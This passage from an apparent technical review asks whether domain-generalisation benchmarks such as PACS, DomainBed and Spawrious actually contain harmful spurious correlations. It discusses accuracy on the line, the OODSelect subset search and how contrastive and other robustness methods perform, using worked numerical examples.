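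The largest gain from 2026 was up to 19 points on green digits, but Lewis and colleagues measured it by comparing their weighted negatives with the ordinary contrastive loss, so it doesn't show how either loss compares with plain supervised training. SpurCon beat a strong baseline without a contrastive loss by 2.0 points on chest X-rays, but every combination of diagnosis and chest tube in that test had also occurred in training.

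## Whether the usual tests contain a harmful spurious correlation

The small gains on the standard benchmarks have two possible explanations. Contrastive losses may fail to stop a classifier from relying on spurious features, or relying on them may do too little harm there for an improvement to show. The second is plausible, since Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of zero on three of the five benchmarks.

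In the running example, suppose colour matches the class for a share $r$ of the target items. A classifier that follows colour then has accuracy $r$, while one that follows the extracted shape has 80% accuracy whatever $r$ is. Ignoring colour therefore helps only if $r$ is below 80%. If the match weakens from 90% in the sources to 85% in the target, colour still predicts the class better than shape does, and a method that removed it completely would score five points below plain training.

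### Accuracy on the line

When researchers train many models on the same source data, the models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy is close to a straight line once both are suitably rescaled. Many have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, since relying on one should raise source accuracy and lower target accuracy.

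Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks instead. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not penalise models for relying on spurious features, and they derive conditions under which a shift does. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) explain in words one such condition, that the spurious correlation must either reverse in the target domain or become weak enough relative to the noise.

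The running example shows why accuracy on the line should then disappear. Suppose that each model follows colour on a random share $\lambda$ of items and the extracted shape on the rest. Its accuracies are

$$\text{source}=0.8+0.1\,\lambda,\qquad \text{target}=0.8+(r-0.8)\,\lambda.$$

Models that rely more on colour always do better on the sources, but $r$ determines whether they also do better on the target. The last column gives the change in target accuracy for each extra point of source accuracy.

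| Colour matches class in the target | Accuracy when following colour | Gain from ignoring colour | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | −10 points | 1 |
| 85% | 85% | −5 points | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 30 points | −3 |
| 10% | 10% | 70 points | −7 |

The slope is positive exactly when ignoring colour lowers accuracy, so a positive slope here means that a method cannot score higher on the test by ignoring colour.

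Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they checked show accuracy on the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the research from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, names DomainBed and WILDS as the sources of the image datasets. The few datasets without this pattern suggest that more could be built by looking for natural interventions, in which an outside event such as a pandemic changes the data. The researchers recommend prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line and being wary of averages across datasets, which can hide large differences between them. Most comparisons of contrastive methods report an average of this kind, over five benchmarks that include PACS and VLCS.

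The pattern also depends on which models one compares. Suppose every model uses colour on half the items and shape on the other half, and the models differ only in their accuracy $a$ when using shape. Source accuracy is then $0.45+0.5a$, and accuracy on a target with the colours reversed is $0.05+0.5a$. The two accuracies are perfectly correlated across models, even though every model loses 40 points on the target. Accuracy on the line is therefore strong evidence of a harmless shift only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the spurious feature. The size of the drop from source to target is also useful, because the correlation does not measure it.

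### Subsets where better models do worse

A target domain can contain different kinds of example, and a spurious feature may help on some and hurt on others. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for examples on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

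1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source data, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the hyperparameters.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out source data, and record which target examples it classifies correctly.
3. Search for a target subset of a chosen size $S$ on which the correlation between source and target accuracy, taken across models, is as low as possible.
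4. Measure the correlation on the same subset with models that played no part in the search.

The search gives each of the $d$ target examples a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}},\ \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{target}}\big)+\lambda\,\big(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2,$$

where $\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{target}}$ contains each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. The penalty keeps the total weight close to $S$. The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% serve to choose its settings, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

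The table shows the largest subset tested whose ordinary (Pearson) correlation was −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for a clear reversal. For the last column, the rank (Spearman) correlation also had to be −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme ones cannot dominate it.

| Target domain | Examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest reversed subset | Reversed by both measures |
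|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 77% | 77% |
| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 47% | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 41% | 10% |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 2,656 | 0.95 | 30% | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 27% | 23% |
| TerraIncognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 25% | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 6% | 0.5% |

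The subset exceeds half the target only for the chest X-rays and possibly for CivilComments. CivilComments is uncertain because the next size tested was 50,000 comments, nearly the whole set. On PACS, the most common benchmark in work on contrastive methods, the largest subset reversed by both measures has 20 sketches.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outlying models do not drive their results. This holds for the X-rays, their main example, but not for every dataset. For the largest subset from Camelyon17's hospital 5 (60,000 images), the ordinary correlation is −0.62 and the rank correlation is +0.28. A few outlying models probably account for the negative correlation.

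The X-ray subset differs slightly from the full target in its medical content. The label "Pleural Other", for conditions of the lining around the lungs, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full target. The proportions by sex, race and presence of support devices also differ. In TerraIncognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, whereas the excluded ones look more like the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight. Language models gave inconsistent descriptions of what distinguished the subsets.

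### Could the selection produce the pattern?

OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising in itself. The main safeguard is testing the selected images on held-out models. If the search had picked images that the weaker models got right by luck, new models would not reproduce the pattern. New models of a similar design might share quirks with the old ones, so Salaudeen and colleagues also used different architecture families for the search and the test, for instance searching with ResNets and testing with vision transformers. The correlations weakened, but the conclusion stayed the same.

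The safeguard does not cover the images, because the final correlations are computed on the same images that the search selected. The results therefore don't show that a new group of patients from the same hospital would contain a similar share of such images. One could test this by using half of the target data to learn what characterises the selected images, then using that description to pick a subset from the other half.

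The size of a subset is also easy to misread. Suppose that the target in the running example has exactly the same distribution as the sources, so nothing has shifted. For each item, colour and extracted shape may each point to the right or the wrong class:

| Colour | Extracted shape | Share of items | Effect of relying more on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | none, always correct |
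| right | wrong | 18% | helps |
| wrong | right | 8% | hurts |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | none, always wrong |

Leaving out two thirds of the items in the second row removes 12% of the total. On the remaining 88%, a classifier that follows shape is right 90.9% of the time and one that follows colour 88.6%, although colour is better on the sources. Nearly nine tenths of the target therefore show the reversed pattern without any shift. Relying on colour does harm on only 8% of the items. Most of the others are in the subset because every model gets them right, which makes the subset larger without affecting the direction of the trend.

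A large reversed subset is thus evidence that models differ in their use of some feature that misleads them on part of the data, but it doesn't show that the feature's relation to the class changed between the source and target domains. Running the same search on held-out source data would be a good control, because only the difference between the two results would reflect the new domain. The example also explains how TerraIncognita can have an estimated correlation shift of zero and still contain a reversed subset of 25%.

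*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports a stronger summary from one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, that the model that is best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. This is possible, but the correlation for the largest X-ray subset was −0.46, which is weak enough that the best source model could still do reasonably well there. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the difference in accuracy, which was only 2.3 points in the example above.

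Wrong labels could produce the same pattern without any spurious feature. In a two-class task, a model that predicts the true class for 90% of images will be marked wrong on about 90% of the mislabelled ones, while a model that does so for 60% will be marked wrong on only about 60%. The better model therefore scores lower on mislabelled images, so OODSelect would tend to select them.

To check for label noise and general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the images that models misclassified most often. The correlation for these images was mostly near zero. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays it was exactly 0.00, probably because almost no model got any of them right, which left no variation to correlate. This check would miss mislabelled images that weak models often "get right". In hospital 5, however, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest images, compared with +0.26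 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

Two other comparisons support the method. Random subsets with more than a few dozen examples kept the strong positive correlation of the full target. Subsets of the images least like the source data, as measured by CLIP, often had positive correlations too, so the reversed subsets are not just collections of unusual images. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of example, and in the longer version that it "is often an artifact". The evidence fits the more cautious wording better.

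Large vision-language models did not show the reversal when they classified the images without training on the source domains. Their accuracies on the source data and on the selected subsets were positively correlated, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against treating this as robustness. Both sets of images may be equally new to these models, or both may have been in their training data, and in either case there is no shift between them. The subsets were also selected for the errors of other models, so they would not reveal cues that only the vision-language models use.

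These results don't show how contrastive methods perform on the reversed subsets, because training loss is not listed among the things that varied between the models. The subsets are public, so researchers could use them to test existing networks trained with PCL or DCCL with little effort. An improvement on the subsets but not on the full target would be good evidence that a contrastive loss reduces reliance on spurious features and that the usual average doesn't reflect this.

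### Spawrious: dogs on the wrong background

Another approach is to build the harmful correlation into the data. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate 152,064 realistic images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, discarding pictures in which a captioning model detected no dog. They controlled the prompts to set how often each breed appeared on each background in each domain. The breeds are equally common in every domain, so differences in class frequency cannot explain the results.

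In the one-to-one tests, each breed has its own usual background in the source domains. In the hardest test, 97% of bulldogs in the first source domain and 87% in the second are in a jungle. The rest are on a beach, a background all four breeds share. In the target, every bulldog is on a mountain, the usual background of dachshunds in the sources. The many-to-many tests link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The target swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

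The table gives target accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Random guessing would score 25%. MMD-AAE, like CORAL, matches the distribution of features across domains.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.2% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 71.3% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 44.5% | 60.6% |
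| Group DRO | 68.7% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 63.5% |
| CORAL | 83.9% | 72.2% | 79.9% | 56.5% | 70.8% |
| MMD-AAE | 82.9% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 58.3% | 71.9% |

CORAL beats plain training by 7.7 points here, compared with 0.2 points in DomainBed. The same method can look useless or valuable depending on the test, which supports the complaint about the standard benchmarks. But invariant risk minimisation, which was designed for unreliable correlations, did worse than plain training, so methods that target harmful correlations don't always help when the test contains one.

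Lynch and colleagues graded the tests as easy, medium or hard by how well plain training did on them, which might have exaggerated plain training's weakness on the hard ones. The grading cannot explain the overall result, however, because CORAL's lead was larger on the easy one-to-one test (11.7 points) than on the hard one (6.5 points).

None of the six methods in the published comparison is contrastive, but the design of the tests shows how difficult they would be for losses that choose pairs by domain. In the one-to-one tests, the background does not indicate the domain. Two bulldogs share a background 85% of the time if they come from different source domains, and 86% of the time on average if they come from the same one. Cross-domain positives therefore do almost nothing extra to make the encoder ignore the background. Same-domain negatives also help little, because two different breeds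 from the same domain almost never share a background.

In the easy many-to-many test, the usual advice about pairs is partly wrong. Bulldogs are on dirt in the first source domain and in a jungle in the second, while dachshunds are the other way round. No two breeds share a background within a domain, so background alone is enough to separate every same-domain negative pair. The only negatives that penalise relying on background are cross-domain pairs, such as a bulldog on dirt from the first domain and a dachshund on dirt from the second. Jeon and colleagues' loss would drop those pairs.

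In the hard many-to-many test, cross-domain positives pair a bulldog on a beach with a bulldog in snow, which discourages the encoder from separating those two backgrounds. But no positive pair links a beach or snow with a mountain or desert. The encoder can therefore keep using the background to tell bulldogs and dachshunds from labradors and corgis, and it is misled when the target swaps the backgrounds. A loss that only rearranges the source pairs has no counterexample to learn from. Generated images of the same dog on a new background could supply one.

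Researchers have also tested contrastive methods on other data with a deliberate correlation. Correct-N-Contrast and SpurCon, for example, substantially raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but that test has no unseen domain. Mahajan and colleagues' chest X-ray test has both an unseen domain and a built-in correlation. MatchDG beat plain training on only one of its three targets, and the hybrid version of MatchDG did so on two. These results suggest that a contrastive loss can help under a harmful correlation, though less reliably than CORAL did on Spawrious.

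### What pooling and sample size can hide

A test with a built-in correlation can still hide the correlation's effect if it mixes examples where the correlation helps the model with examples where it hurts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports results for models trained on text in which a cue about an actor correlates with the label. The researchers tested each model on text without the cue, text where the cue matched the label, and text where the cue contradicted it.

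| Test text | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Simple average | 73.4% | 70.4% |

Plain training is three points more accurate on average, but its accuracy varies by 29.6 points between conditions, compared with 5.5 for invariant risk minimisation. Invariant risk minimisation did reduce reliance on the cue, which the average alone does not show, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on text without the cue. Which model is better depends on how often the cue will be misleading in use.

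The amount of training data also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares methods on a version of Colored MNIST at different sample sizes, using a network trained on greyscale digits as the ceiling. With 500 training images, plain training scored 69.0% and the greyscale network 82.0%. With 2,000 images, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%. Invariant risk minimisation beat plain training by 3.0 points with 500 images and by 1.0 with 2,000. When the stable feature is easy to learn and examples are plentiful, a special method may therefore have little to correct, even if the correlation is harmful.

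The same paper suggests why methods that do well on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST may disappoint on DomainBed. In datasets like Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly between groups, so it is easier to detect and remove. In DomainBed, the shifts are subtle and spread over many features. If this explanation is right, the standard benchmarks may still contain spurious correlations that existing methods cannot find.

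### Disagreement about what a benchmark should contain

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good test of domain generalisation should limit concept shift, meaning change in how the label depends on the input. This is a sensible position, because when colour reverses in the running example, the best predictor for the target domain uses colour the opposite way, and nothing in the source data reveals that. Such a test may measure how well a method's assumptions happen to match the shift the designer chose.

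The two positions suit different purposes. A hospital concerned about a new scanner needs to know whether a model can still recognise disease in images that look different, and PACS-style benchmarks come closer to testing that. If the concern is that a model detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, the test needs to include untreated patients with a collapsed lung and no tube. Good results on the first kind of test are weak evidence that a model will do well on the second.

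Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. A cue that raises average accuracy in every hospital is arguably a legitimate predictor. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge this view but reply that the average may hide harm to particular groups of patients. The definition of a spurious feature as one that is unreliable outside the source domains does not resolve the disagreement, because a cue can be reliable on average and wrong for nearly everyone in a small group.

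Methods that estimate target accuracy from unlabelled data cannot replace a suitable test. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates these methods and finds that they fail on datasets whose subgroups have a strong spurious correlation. On the seven classes of PACS taken one at a time, where there is no such correlation, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.64 to 0.79. The estimates are thus least reliable when a user would most need a warning, and detecting the problem still requires labelled examples in which the cue does not match the class.
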